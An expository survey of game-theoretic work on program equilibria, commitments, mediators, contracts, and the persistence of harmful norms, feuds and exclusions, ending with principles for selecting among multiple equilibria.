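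DupocBot's behavior against itself is less obvious, because each copy seems to need proof of the other's cooperation first. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. Under the theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, the system can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that the two copies cooperate. Their code makes them cooperate if there is a proof of this, so the theorem applies and a proof exists. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that a version of this argument works for proofs of limited length, so two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough.

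The argument does not depend on the payoffs. Suppose a program performs the ritual if it can prove that its opponent will, and otherwise defects and fines. By the same reasoning, two copies of this program perform the ritual, and a player whose program skips it gets at most −2. Proof search makes both good and bad program equilibria less sensitive to how the programs are worded.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, because they can submit programs that ignore their input. But two programs that always defect are only weakly stable, because a player who switches to DupocBot still gets 1, and will get 2 if the other player later switches too. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated the prisoner's dilemma using replicator dynamics, in which programs with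 higher payoffs become more common. Giving programs more information about each other increased cooperation.

A program can also run its opponent's program. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, until one program cooperates without simulating. With ε = 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that with three players each simulation starts almost two more, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. Even with two players, this program can enforce far fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's.

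Simulation eliminates some bad equilibria. Suppose both programs defect outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its move. Both always end up defecting, but this is not an equilibrium. If one player switched to unconditional cooperation, the other program would cooperate nine times in ten, and the player who switched would get 1.8 on average instead of 1. But two programs that always defect without simulating are still in equilibrium, because neither player can influence the other's move.

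### Commitments that depend on commitments

Conditional promises can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids this by making each player's commitment depend on the other's commitment rather than on the other's move. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, and a tough one never cooperates. It is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate. It is also an equilibrium for both to hire tough ones, because neither spouse would gain by switching to a flexible lawyer, who would be just as aggressive against a tough one.

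Their general theorem covers every finite two-player game. Each player submits three things: a proposed outcome, which may be a lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back move. If both propose the same outcome, their numbers together determine the result of any lottery, and neither player can bias it. If the proposals differ, or someone declines to make one, both fall-back moves take effect. Players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least their minmax payoff, by choosing fall-back moves that hold the other to that payoff. Joint lotteries extend what players can achieve beyond Tennenholtz's result, and in one game they raise the highest equal payoff from 3⅛ to 5.

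Kalai and colleagues call these commitments voluntary because either player can refuse to make one. But refusing does not protect a player from the other's fall-back move. In the game with fines, both players can propose the ritual and name "defect and fine" as their fall-back. A player who declines then gets at most −2.

With this form, mismatched proposals can also hurt both players. If Ana proposes mutual cooperation, Ben proposes a lottery that favours him, and both have the same fall-back of defecting and fining, each gets −3, whereas each would have got 1 by defecting without any device. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a great deal of coordination. They compare the players to a buyer and seller in an office full of contracts, who complete a sale only if they sign the same one. They expect the two to choose the same contract if they can talk beforehand,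 but think it unlikely otherwise. They also suggest looking for devices that generate only efficient outcomes.

### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

A mediator plays for those who delegate to it, but cannot force anyone to delegate. If its plan makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, the result is a mediated equilibrium. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that Monderer and Tennenholtz, who introduced the concept, proved in 2009 that every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium that maximises the players' total payoff.

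For the running prisoner's dilemma, let the mediator cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If both delegate, each gets 2, and a player who withdraws gets at most 1. Delegating is also not the only equilibrium, since neither player delegating remains one. If Ben defects without delegating, Ana gets 1 whether she defects or delegates, so she gains nothing by delegating.

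Delegating is at least as good for Ana as any other choice whatever Ben does, and strictly better if he delegates. This makes the bad equilibrium much less of a threat than the hare equilibrium in the stag hunt, where a hunter who tries for the stag alone gives up 3. Ana can delegate without trusting Ben, though she does have to trust the mediator.

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, analyse the same kind of mediator and find that delegation meets an even stronger condition. No group of delegators can benefit all its members by jointly switching to other moves, whatever the players outside the group do. They add that the prisoner's dilemma is essentially the only game in which a mediator can achieve this knowing only who has delegated. In other games, the mediator must also see the moves of players who have not delegated.

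Some theorists require equilibria to withstand joint deviations. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. "Nobody delegates" fails this test, since both players would gain by delegating together. Every bad equilibrium also fails by definition, because all the players could move together to the better one. But the test assumes that players can coordinate their move, and the selection problem arises because they may be unable to.

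The result also depends on the mediator's plan. In the game with fines, a mediator could perform the ritual for both players if both delegate and, if only one does, defect on that player's behalf and fine the other. For any r up to 3, it is then stable for both to delegate, which leaves each player with 1 − r. If the players choose the plan themselves, as in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, they have to agree on a good one.

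### Contracts and side payments

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) considers a contract that makes each defector pay the other player 1.5 units. In the running example, a player facing a cooperator then gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, and a player facing a defector gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium once the contract is in force.

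Players still have to sign a contract for it to take effect. If it needs both signatures and the players decide at the same time, signing alone has no effect, so each may as well refuse if the other does. Both can therefore refuse and then defect, an equilibrium that Tewolde and colleagues note in their version of contracting.

Letting each player promise payments without the other's consent can make outcomes worse. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a version of Chicken in which the players' total payoff is highest, at 3, if Ana swerves and Ben drives straight. Ana gets only 1 in that outcome, but she can promise to pay Ben 20 if it happens. Swerving while Ben drives straight would then leave her with −19, so he can be sure that she won't swerve, and he swerves instead. Ana gets 2, Ben gets 0, and she never pays the 20. Matthew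 Jackson and Simon Wilkie proved in 2005 that in some games with an efficient equilibrium, simultaneous promises of unlimited size leave only inefficient equilibria.

Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to let players promise only small amounts at a time, and to continue to another round of promises only if everyone agrees. In one example, Ana gets 10 and Ben loses 3 if both choose B, both get 0 if they choose A, and both lose 2 if their choices differ. Without payments, they choose A. Over six rounds, Ana promises Ben 1 more unit each time if both choose B, which brings her payoff to 4 and his to 3. If either departs from the plan, they stop and play A. This threat is credible because a promise of 1 unit is too small to make it worthwhile for either player to switch to B alone.

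This design adds efficient equilibria to almost any game, but doesn't remove the others. The players may refuse to go beyond the first round, or disagree about how to share the gain. Geffner and colleagues argue that the harm is limited, because any player can end the promises after the first small step. New inefficient equilibria therefore can't be far from the original ones, which is an advantage over fines.

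A trusted outsider can sometimes remove a bad equilibrium for free. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz cite a 2004 result by Monderer and Tennenholtz that an outsider can make the strategies in any Nash equilibrium dominant by promising payments that the outsider never has to make. In the stag hunt, the outsider could promise 4 units to anyone who hunts stag while the other hunts hare. Hunting stag then yields 4 whatever the other does, while hunting hare yields 3. Both hunt stag, so the outsider pays nothing. Fixing the one-shot prisoner's dilemma this way would be expensive, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium and the outsider would have to pay each cooperator at least 1 unit.

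### Designs that leave only efficient outcomes

Xiong's protocol achieves full implementation without side payments. In each round of negotiation, the players announce binding commitments in a fixed order, then vote in turn on the whole package. If all accept, it takes effect, and anyone who breaks it suffers a penalty worse than any outcome of the game. If anyone refuses, the players start another round, and after K failed rounds they play without commitments.

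One round is enough for the running prisoner's dilemma. Failed talks lead to mutual defection, so each player can secure 1 by refusing.

1. Ana announces that she will cooperate.
2. If Ben announces that he will defect, Ana refuses the package, because it would give her 0. Both then defect, and Ben gets 1.
3. If Ben announces that he will cooperate, both accept, because 2 is better than 1. So he announces cooperation.
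4. Had Ana announced defection, she could have got no more than 1, because Ben would refuse any package that gave him 0. So she announces cooperation.

When players vote in turn, every subgame-perfect equilibrium ends in mutual cooperation. If everyone else has accepted, the last player's vote decides the outcome, which prevents players from each refusing because the other does.

Xiong proves the general result for finite games in which players move in turn, if no player is indifferent between two outcomes unless all players are. A player can always veto the first round and get the payoff from a negotiation with one fewer round, so adding a round never lowers anyone's payoff. As long as the outcome is inefficient, an extra round raises payoffs. Payoffs cannot rise forever in a finite game, so with enough rounds every equilibrium is efficient.

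Christoffersen and colleagues instead use side payments and let one player propose a contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose Ana makes the offer and Ben alone answers it. She proposes the fine of 1.5 for defectors, plus a fee that Ben pays her on signing. If Ben refuses, both defect and he gets 1, so he accepts any fee below 1. Ana can therefore get as close to 3 as she likes, but no more than 3, because the two have at most 4 to share and Ben can secure 1. In equilibrium she must get exactly 3 and he 1, which is possible only if both cooperate. All the gain from cooperating goes to Ana, whereas Xiong's protocol gives each player 2.

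Christoffersen and colleagues state their theorem for any number of agents and any game in which every agent can observe the full situation. It requires contracts that can reward or penalise every relevant action, and payments large enough to outweigh any temptation. In their formal model, all the agents vote on a contract at once, so everyone refusing is an equilibrium of the vote, as it is for Tewolde and colleagues, unless agents vote as if their own vote will be decisive. Having the agents vote in turn would avoid this problem.

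Both designs also need refusal to have a fixed consequence. Suppose Ana and Ben negotiate before playing the repeated game with fines, and both expect that if Ben rejects an offer of mutual cooperation, they will play the equilibrium in which he exploits her. Ben then rejects the offer, because exploiting her gives him 3 and cooperating gives him 2. To win his agreement, Ana would have to give him more than 3 of the available 4, leaving her with less than 1. She does better to offer nothing, and both defect. Xiong's condition excludes such threats by requiring that every player have a unique equilibrium payoff when talks fail. Christoffersen and colleagues exclude them by letting behaviour depend only on the current state of the game, which doesn't include rejected contracts.

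## What keeps a harmful rule, a feud or an exclusion going?

A protocol that rules out inefficient outcomes helps a group only if someone sets it up before play begins. Most groups that live with a harmful rule, a feud or an exclusion never had such a protocol. Each member may want the arrangement to end and still lose by being the only one to abandon it. How firmly it holds depends on how many people must abandon it together to gain from doing so, which may be as few as two or as many as most of a community.

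### A prison at 99 degrees

Jessica Taylor's thermostat example (2023) is a simple numerical model of a harmful rule. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The prison's temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the settings, and everyone wants it as low as possible. If they played only one round, all of them would choose 30, because turning a dial down always cools the prison a little. But they play repeatedly, under a rule that everyone sets 99. If anyone goes lower, everyone sets 100 in the next round as punishment and then returns to 99. If anyone goes below 100 during the punishment round, everyone sets 100 again in the next one.

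If one prisoner sets 30, the temperature falls to 98.31 and she gains 0.69 degrees. The next round is then at 100 instead of 99, so she loses 1 degree. If she sets 30 during a punishment round, she gains 0.7 degrees but causes another round at 100, and again loses 1 degree. She does not gain overall from either deviation if δ is at least 0.7, so the arrangement is subgame perfect. Nobody benefits from the rule, and the prisoners have no conflict of interest.

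Many readers found this absurd and asked why anyone would punish a prisoner for cooling the room. They have a point if the punishment is to set the dials to 100 for ever. Nothing worse can follow once that punishment has begun, so every prisoner would do better to turn their dial down. The one-round punishment avoids this problem because a prisoner who refuses to take part prolongs the punishment, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's scheme for two players.

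A better objection is that rebels might persist. If one prisoner stays at 30 whatever happens, the others can hold the temperature at 99.3, which leaves her 0.3 degrees worse off than under the rule. If two stay at 30, the temperature is 98.6 even when the other 98 punish them in every round, so the rebels are better off than under the rule. If the second prisoner is sure that the first won't give in, he knows the punishment will continue whatever he does. Turning his own dial down then cools the room by 0.7 degrees and doesn't make later rounds any worse for him. The third and fourth prisoners can reason the same way, until all hundred dials are at 30. Without discounting, a single round at 30 degrees would make up for 230 rounds at 99.3 for the first rebel.

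The rule is still an equilibrium, because Nash's definition holds everyone else's strategy fixed. Under these strategies, the prisoners expect a rebel to return to the rule in the next round, no matter how many times she has refused. People who learn from what they see would soon stop expecting that.

A milder rule is harder to escape. If the rule is 80 and the punishment is still a round at 100, 29 people must rebel permanently to do better than under the rule while the others keep punishing. The first rebel also loses 19.3 degrees in every round she rebels alone, compared with 0.3 under the harsher rule.

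Mistakes can also make the rule collapse. Suppose each prisoner sometimes sets 30 by accident. If someone else's accident has already triggered the punishment, deliberately departing from the rule in the same round brings no extra punishment. With an error rate of 1% per prisoner, 63% of rounds contain at least one accident. Even extremely patient prisoners will follow the rule at 99 only if each errs less than about 0.36% of the time. A rule at 80 can withstand an error rate of about 3.3% because its punishment is 20 times as severe, but at that rate the prisoners spend nearly every round at 100.

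The example also does not explain how the prisoners came to follow such a rule. One critic simulated agents that started with a random mix of four strategies and tended to switch to those that were doing well. In all ten runs, every agent ended up at 30 within 10,000 steps. This suggests that learners are unlikely to arrive at 99, but the simulation did not test whether a group already there would leave. Other critics suggested that the rule might have made sense when the prison was freezing, or that a tyrant might have imposed it. These origins could explain a real taboo but are not part of the model.

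### Punishing people who do not punish

In the prison, a refusal to punish brings the same penalty on everyone, but in real groups the person who lets an offence pass may be the only one to suffer for it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled this in 1986 and called a rule that requires people to punish non-punishers a metanorm.

In his simulation, 20 agents take turns deciding whether to defect. An agent that defects gains 3 units, and each of the others loses 1. Each of the others has the same chance S of seeing the defection. S varies from one occasion to the next, and the agent knows it before deciding. An agent that sees a defection can punish the defector, who then loses 9 units while the punisher loses 2. Agents differ in boldness and vengefulness. An agent defects when S is below its boldness, and its vengefulness is the chance that it punishes a defection it sees. Agents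 with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and mutations occasionally change a trait.

In this version, vengeful agents lose units when they punish, while everyone shares the benefit. Vengefulness declines, boldness rises, and the norm against defecting collapses. Axelrod then added a metanorm, which lets agents punish anyone they notice ignoring a defection. Each time this happens, the punished agent loses 9 units and the punisher loses 2. He ran the game with the metanorm five times, for 100 generations each, and the norm against defecting took hold every time.

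In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) ran Axelrod's metanorms model, in which agents can also be punished for failing to punish, 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed. They explain that very timid agents defect only when hardly anyone can see them. An agent that sees such a defection is probably the only witness, so it is unlikely to be punished for ignoring it. Agents that don't punish spread because they don't lose payoff by punishing others, and bolder agents then spread too.

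The norm also depended on severe penalties. In a single round, an agent could in principle be punished 342 times for failing to punish others, losing 3,078 units in total, compared with a gain of 3 from defecting. When Galan and Izquierdo cut these penalties, and punishers' losses from imposing them, to a tenth, the norm soon collapsed. A separate replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results. It also found that agents did not need to be equally ready to punish defectors and non-punishers, whereas Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm unlikely to last unless they were.

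Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm lasted in almost all runs when they raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10. Agents then defected more often where others could see them, so non-punishers were easier to catch. A norm that people have a strong reason to break may therefore be easier to maintain than one they have little reason to break.

The same arithmetic shows that a metanorm could protect a harmful rule. When everyone punishes, an agent that defects gains 3 while each of its peers loses 1, which puts it 4 units ahead. It can expect to lose 171S from punishment by its 19 peers, each of whom can expect to lose 2S by punishing it. It therefore stays ahead only if S is below 4/169, which is the stable level of boldness. If defecting gains the agent 10 instead of 3, the level is 11/169. If the forbidden act gains the agent 10 and also benefits each of the others by 1, the level is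 9/169. That is still more than twice the level in Axelrod's original model and high enough for agents to catch non-punishers, so they could keep up a ban on something that would benefit them all.

### Enforcing a rule to hide one's doubts

People may also enforce a rule they dislike to look sincere. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) call this false enforcement. They argue that people who comply against their private beliefs criticise rule-breakers because they worry that others will see through them. In a witch hunt, for example, the accused can save themselves by naming their neighbours, which adds to the fear that produces more accusations.

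Their model has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few are true believers, who always follow the rule. The rest oppose it, with convictions that range from just above 0 to 0.38. The pressure on an opponent is the share of its neighbours enforcing the rule minus the share enforcing the opposite. An opponent complies if the pressure exceeds its conviction, and also enforces the rule if the pressure exceeds its conviction by more than 0.125. If three of its eight neighbours enforce the rule and none enforce the opposite, the pressure is 0.375, which turns an opponent into an enforcer if its conviction is below 0.25. About two-thirds of opponents have convictions that low.

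At the start, nobody enforces anything. Five believers scattered at random among 995 opponents have no lasting effect. But if the five are neighbours, they can pressure some of the opponents beside them into enforcing the rule too. These recruits pressure their own neighbours, and enforcement spreads until nearly everyone is enforcing a rule that more than 99% of them oppose. By then everyone around the believers complies, so the believers stop enforcing. Adding an equal number of opponents as stubborn as the believers did not prevent these cascades.

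The cascades depended on agents seeing only their neighbours. When every agent could see all the others, universal enforcement was still an equilibrium, but a handful of believers could not bring it about. Replacing more than about a tenth of the local ties with random ones also prevented cascades. Centola and colleagues explain that with the random ties, neighbourhoods overlapped less and agents got a more accurate picture of how few supported the rule.

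Unlike the thermostat example, false enforcement shows how a harmful rule could spread through a population that did not start with it. It also suggests that sincere belief could end such a rule. In one variant, agents that had enforced the rule for a long time came to believe in it. They no longer had doubts to hide, so they stopped enforcing, and the pressure on the remaining doubters fell. Eventually two-thirds of the population were breaking the rule.

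These agents follow fixed thresholds and do not calculate payoffs. When Centola and colleagues published the model, they knew of no empirical study that clearly favoured their mechanism over its rivals. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) later provided some direct evidence for it. In a wine-tasting experiment, people who had gone along with a mistaken majority rated the lone dissenter lower in public but not in private.

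### Exclusion that spreads by contact

A group may not need to pay anyone to enforce an exclusion. *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976) describes a caste society in which anyone who deals with an outcast becomes one too.

An exclusion can continue even if nobody dislikes the outcasts. Suppose anyone who trades with an outcast becomes one. A shopkeeper has 100 customers, each worth 1 unit a year to her, and an outcast offers her business worth 10. If she accepts, her customers will leave to avoid becoming outcasts and losing their own trading partners. She would gain 10 and lose 100, so she turns the outcast away. Customers who leave her protect their own livelihoods, whereas someone who imposes a fine has to give something up.

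Two rebels were enough in the prison at 99 degrees, but here the shopkeeper would lose 90 units by joining forces with the outcast. She breaks even only if 90 of her customers ignore the rule too. A group of that size could set up its own market, but each member would want to be sure of the others before joining.

*Spontaneous Discrimination* derives a similar result for race. Before two people decide whether to deal with each other, each sees rough information about the other's past associates, including those associates' race. Even if everybody is tolerant, people may deal only with their own race and avoid anyone who has even an indirect link to the other race. Associating with one's own race becomes valuable because other people reward it.

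*Caste system* (Hoff, 2016) describes caste as a dramatic example of an institution that each person may find it worthwhile to conform to because others do. Hoff adds that abolishing an institution by law may not change how people understand it or how they behave. Akerlof's model suggests one reason. If the law doesn't change the shopkeeper's expectations about her customers, she will keep turning outcasts away. The model explains less about caste violence, because in its equilibrium nobody breaks the code and so nobody is punished.

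### Contagious punishment among strangers

People can shun outcasts only if they know who the outcasts are. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) proves that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes systematically with their behaviour. It also shows that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation without labels, even if each member knows only what has happened to them.

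As Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain, Kandori and Glenn Ellison sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with a form of grim trigger. A player who meets a defector defects against every later partner. Those partners then do the same, and defection spreads until it comes back to the player who started it.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev pair off at random in each round and play the running prisoner's dilemma, without fines.

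1. Ana defects against Ben and gets 3. Ben will now defect against everyone, and so will Ana.
2. In the next round, there is a one-in-three chance that Ana and Ben meet again, which leaves Carla and Dev unaffected. Otherwise, one of them meets Carla and the other meets Dev.
3. Once Carla and Dev have each met a defector, everyone defects, and all four get 1 in every later round.

Ana may get 3 a second time before the punishment reaches her, so deterring her takes more patience than in a fixed pair. The threshold for δ is about 0.69, compared with 0.5.

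Ben does better by passing the defection on than by continuing to cooperate to contain the damage. Cooperating would lower his payoff in the next round by 1 unit, whoever he met. If he met one of the two remaining cooperators, it would also leave that person uninfected for one more round, but on average this chance is worth less than half a unit to him. The threat is credible because he gains by carrying it out.

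In a larger community, defection takes longer to spread to everyone, and a victim may have more to gain by slowing it down. Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) solves this by moderating the punishment with a public random signal, which can trigger a return to cooperation by everyone. The punishment has to be severe enough to deter the first defection, but mild enough that victims have little reason to contain the spread. The resulting equilibrium does not require extreme patience, and it survives small amounts of noise while remaining nearly efficient.

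Without such a signal, the collapse is permanent, and Carla and Dev get 1 per round even though they did nothing wrong. Neither can restore cooperation alone, because a player who cooperates among defectors gets 0, and partners who did not meet that player in that round would not know about it.

A few players who never cooperate can do much more damage than occasional mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, study anonymous games in which some players may always take the same action. They prove that cooperation is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma with random matching if the number of such players is uncertain in a sufficiently smooth way. Universal defection may therefore need no particular rule or history to explain it when players cannot identify one another.

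*Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies large communities in which players observe each other imperfectly. It looks for equilibria in which two partners never play a Pareto-dominated equilibrium of their current round, counting the effects on their future payoffs. The best of these uses a version of contagion that tolerates some apparent defections, but the community still does worse as noise increases.

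### How a mistake becomes a feud

Two players who know each other can also turn an accident into a lasting conflict. Suppose both play grim trigger in the running prisoner's dilemma, and each makes the wrong move by mistake 1% of the time. Both do what they intended in a given round with probability 0.99², or 98.01%. The first mistake therefore comes after about 50 rounds on average, and from then on both intend to defect forever. As in Wolitzky's example of noisy signals, patient players do worst. Each player's expected average payoff is about 1.92 when δ is 0.8, but 1.34 when δ is 0.99.

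Tit for tat looks more forgiving, because a player who uses it retaliates only once for each defection. But if both players use it, each retaliation provokes another:

- **After one mistake,** the players alternate between exploiting and being exploited, for payoffs of 3 and 0.
- **A second mistake** has an even chance of restoring mutual cooperation or of starting mutual defection, depending on whose it is.
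- **During mutual defection,** a mistaken act of cooperation starts the alternation again.

In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes: both cooperate, both defect, only Ana defects, and only Ben defects. Their average payoff is (2 + 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1.5, instead of 2. This holds for any small error rate that is the same for both players. If they make fewer mistakes, feuds start less often but last longer, because ending one takes another mistake.

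A player can also misread another's actions. Nakao and Chai (2011), in *Criminal conflict*, ask why a single robbery or murder sometimes leads to large-scale violence between tribes or ethnic groups. They point out that groups may disagree about what counts as an offence, so one side may take an innocent act as an insult. In many societies, an offence against one member also makes the whole community want revenge, even at the risk of retaliation.

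### Feuds that are stable and punishments that end

A costly fight may itself be an equilibrium, or it may be a temporary punishment that keeps cooperation going. The prisoner's dilemma with fines allows both. Under its cooperative penal code, after any departure the players fine each other for one round, getting −3 each, and then cooperate again. If each player makes a mistake 1% of the time, they spend only about 2% of rounds in punishment and average about 1.89 each per round.

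Suppose instead that Ana and Ben both defect in every round and also fine each other in odd rounds. If either departs from this rule, both defect and fine in the next round, and the cycle restarts from there. A player who refuses to impose a fine when it is due saves 1 unit but gets −3 in the next round instead of 1, and the cycle then continues one round late. Over the whole future, the player gains nothing by refusing if δ is at least 1/3. In the rounds without fines, defecting without fining is already each player's best move. The feud is therefore subgame perfect, and patient players average about −1 each per round.

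The feud lasts because it has quiet rounds. If the players fined each other in every round forever, each would get −3 per round. That is below the minmax payoff of −2, so constant fining is not stable.

| Conflict | Payoffs while it lasts | What happens if one player stops fighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for tat after a mistake | 3 and 0 in turn | Cooperation resumes |
| Grim trigger after a mistake | 1 each | That player gets 0 instead of 1 |
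| Fines under the cooperative code | −3 each for one round | The round of fines repeats |
| Fines in every other round | −3 and 1 in turn, for both | Fines replace the next quiet round |

In the tit-for-tat feud, the players fail to see a better reply, since for δ above 1/2 either would gain by letting one defection pass. In the other three cases, each player is already making the best reply to the other's strategy. Someone who watched a single round of mutual fines could not tell whether it belonged to the cooperative code or the feud, because the two differ in what the players expect to do next.

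Feuds between families can combine several of these mechanisms. Centola and colleagues describe honour cultures in which a man who fails to carry out a vendetta gets a reputation as a coward and may expose his family to further attacks, so he is punished for refusing to punish. Anyone who befriends him risks the same reputation, which gives his friends a reason to avoid him.

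## Which of many equilibria does game theory predict?

Cooperation, pointless rituals and feuds can all be equilibria of the same game, so predicting which one players will reach requires a further principle. Theorists have proposed principles based on the payoffs or risks of the equilibria, what a group could agree to, how a population changes over time, and what people expect of each other. These principles often give different predictions, even for the running example.

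### The better equilibrium or the safer one

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two principles in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Under payoff dominance, players choose the equilibrium that gives everyone more than any other. Under risk dominance, they choose the strategy that does better if the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance where the two conflict, though Harsanyi later changed his mind.

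Suppose again that players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, without fines, consider only grim trigger and always defecting. For any discount factor δ, the row player's payoffs are:

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Grim trigger** | 2 | δ |
| **Always defect** | 3 − 2δ | 1 |

As before, grim trigger is a best reply to itself when δ ≥ 1/2. Against an opponent equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger yields (2 + δ)/2 on average and always defecting yields (4 − 2δ)/2. Grim trigger is at least as good if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. So when δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, cooperation is an equilibrium and payoff dominance selects it, but risk dominance selects permanent defection.

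More generally, a player should choose grim trigger only if the chance that the other player will do so is at least (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is 96% at δ = 0.51 and 25% at δ = 0.8.

The two thresholds also depend on different payoffs. If a player who cooperated with a defector got −1 instead of 0, the risk-dominance threshold would rise from 2/3 to 3/4. The equilibrium threshold would stay at 1/2, because nobody is exploited when both players follow grim trigger. In *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, Blonski and Spagnolo (2015) use this comparison with always defecting to measure how risky cooperation is. Their measure is zero at the same discount factor that earlier work had derived from axioms, and experimenters have since tested the idea on people.

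Fines make cooperation less risky. Suppose players choose between always defecting and following the cooperative penal code, under which any departure triggers a round of mutual fines. A player who follows the code against a constant defector gets 0 in every round, while the defector gets 3 once and −2 from then on. Cooperation is now risk dominant from δ = 0.4 upward.

The same fines can make a harmful ritual risk dominant. With δ = 0.9 and a ritual that lowers a player's payoff by 1.5, the payoffs are:

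| | Other follows the ritual code | Other always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Follow the ritual code** | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| **Always defect** | −1.7 | 1 |

A player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow the ritual or always defect expects −0.275 from following the ritual and −0.35 from always defecting. Risk dominance therefore selects the ritual, although both players would get 1.5 more per round if they always defected. If the players also consider the cooperative code, the code risk-dominates each of the other two plans, so the prediction depends on which plans they consider.

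Payoff dominance would never select the ritual over either alternative, but it doesn't select between equilibria that players rank differently. For example, patient players can sustain an arrangement worth 2 to each of them, or one worth 2.4 to Ana and 1.2 to Ben, and neither is better for both.

### Groups that can agree

Talking may not help players reach the best equilibrium, as Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. In the running example at δ = 0.8, a player who intends to defect gets 1.4 if the other plays grim trigger and 1 otherwise. Such a player would therefore also promise to cooperate, so the other player learns nothing from the promise.

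Some theorists ask which equilibria would survive if groups could coordinate. In a strong equilibrium, no group can make all its members better off by changing strategies together. This test is too demanding for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which has no strong equilibrium because both players would gain by leaving its only Nash equilibrium together. In 1987 Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a milder test, which rules out an equilibrium only if a group can gain by a joint change that no smaller group within it would then want to abandon. Equilibria that pass are called coalition-proof.

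Mutual defection passes this test in the one-shot game, because two players who agreed to cooperate would each then defect. Always defecting fails in the repeated game with δ of at least 1/2, because the players can switch together to grim trigger and neither will then want to deviate. The prison at 99 degrees also fails, because two prisoners can gain by rebelling together and neither then gains by giving in.

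### Agreeing to forgive

If players can negotiate before the game, they can presumably also negotiate after a defection. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that this undermines grim trigger. Once someone has defected, both players face a payoff of 1 per round when they could get 2 by cooperating. One will propose overlooking the defection, and the other has every reason to agree. But if both expect this, defection goes unpunished and neither has a reason to cooperate.

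Their remedy starts from a condition they call weak renegotiation-proofness. A subgame-perfect equilibrium meets it if none of the continuations it prescribes after different histories is worse for both players than another. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently arrived at the same definition.

Cooperation can meet the condition if the victim benefits from the punishment. Suppose Ana defects. In the next round she must cooperate while Ben defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If she refuses, she faces the same punishment in the following round.

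- **By defecting,** Ana gains 1 now and gets 0 instead of 2 in the next round, so it doesn't pay if 2δ ≥ 1.
- **By refusing the penance,** she gets 1 instead of 0 and has to start it again, which gives the same condition.
- **By waiving it,** Ben would get 2 instead of 3, so he has no reason to forgive her early.

The threshold for cooperation is 1/2, the same as for grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with showing that renegotiation leaves this threshold unchanged in the prisoner's dilemma, and they note that this is unusual. In the dilemma, one player can be held to the minmax payoff while the other gets more than under cooperation.

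In other games, the freedom to forgive can destroy cooperation. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives this example, which two players play twice:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the one-shot game, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose B, and another for both to choose C. If the players care enough about the second round, they can sustain A in the first by agreeing to play B next if both comply and C if anyone cheats. A cheater gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in the second. If the players can talk again before the second round, however, they will choose B over C even after someone has cheated. The threat of C then no longer deters cheating, so they can't sustain A, the best first-round outcome, and each gets 3 in that round instead of 4.

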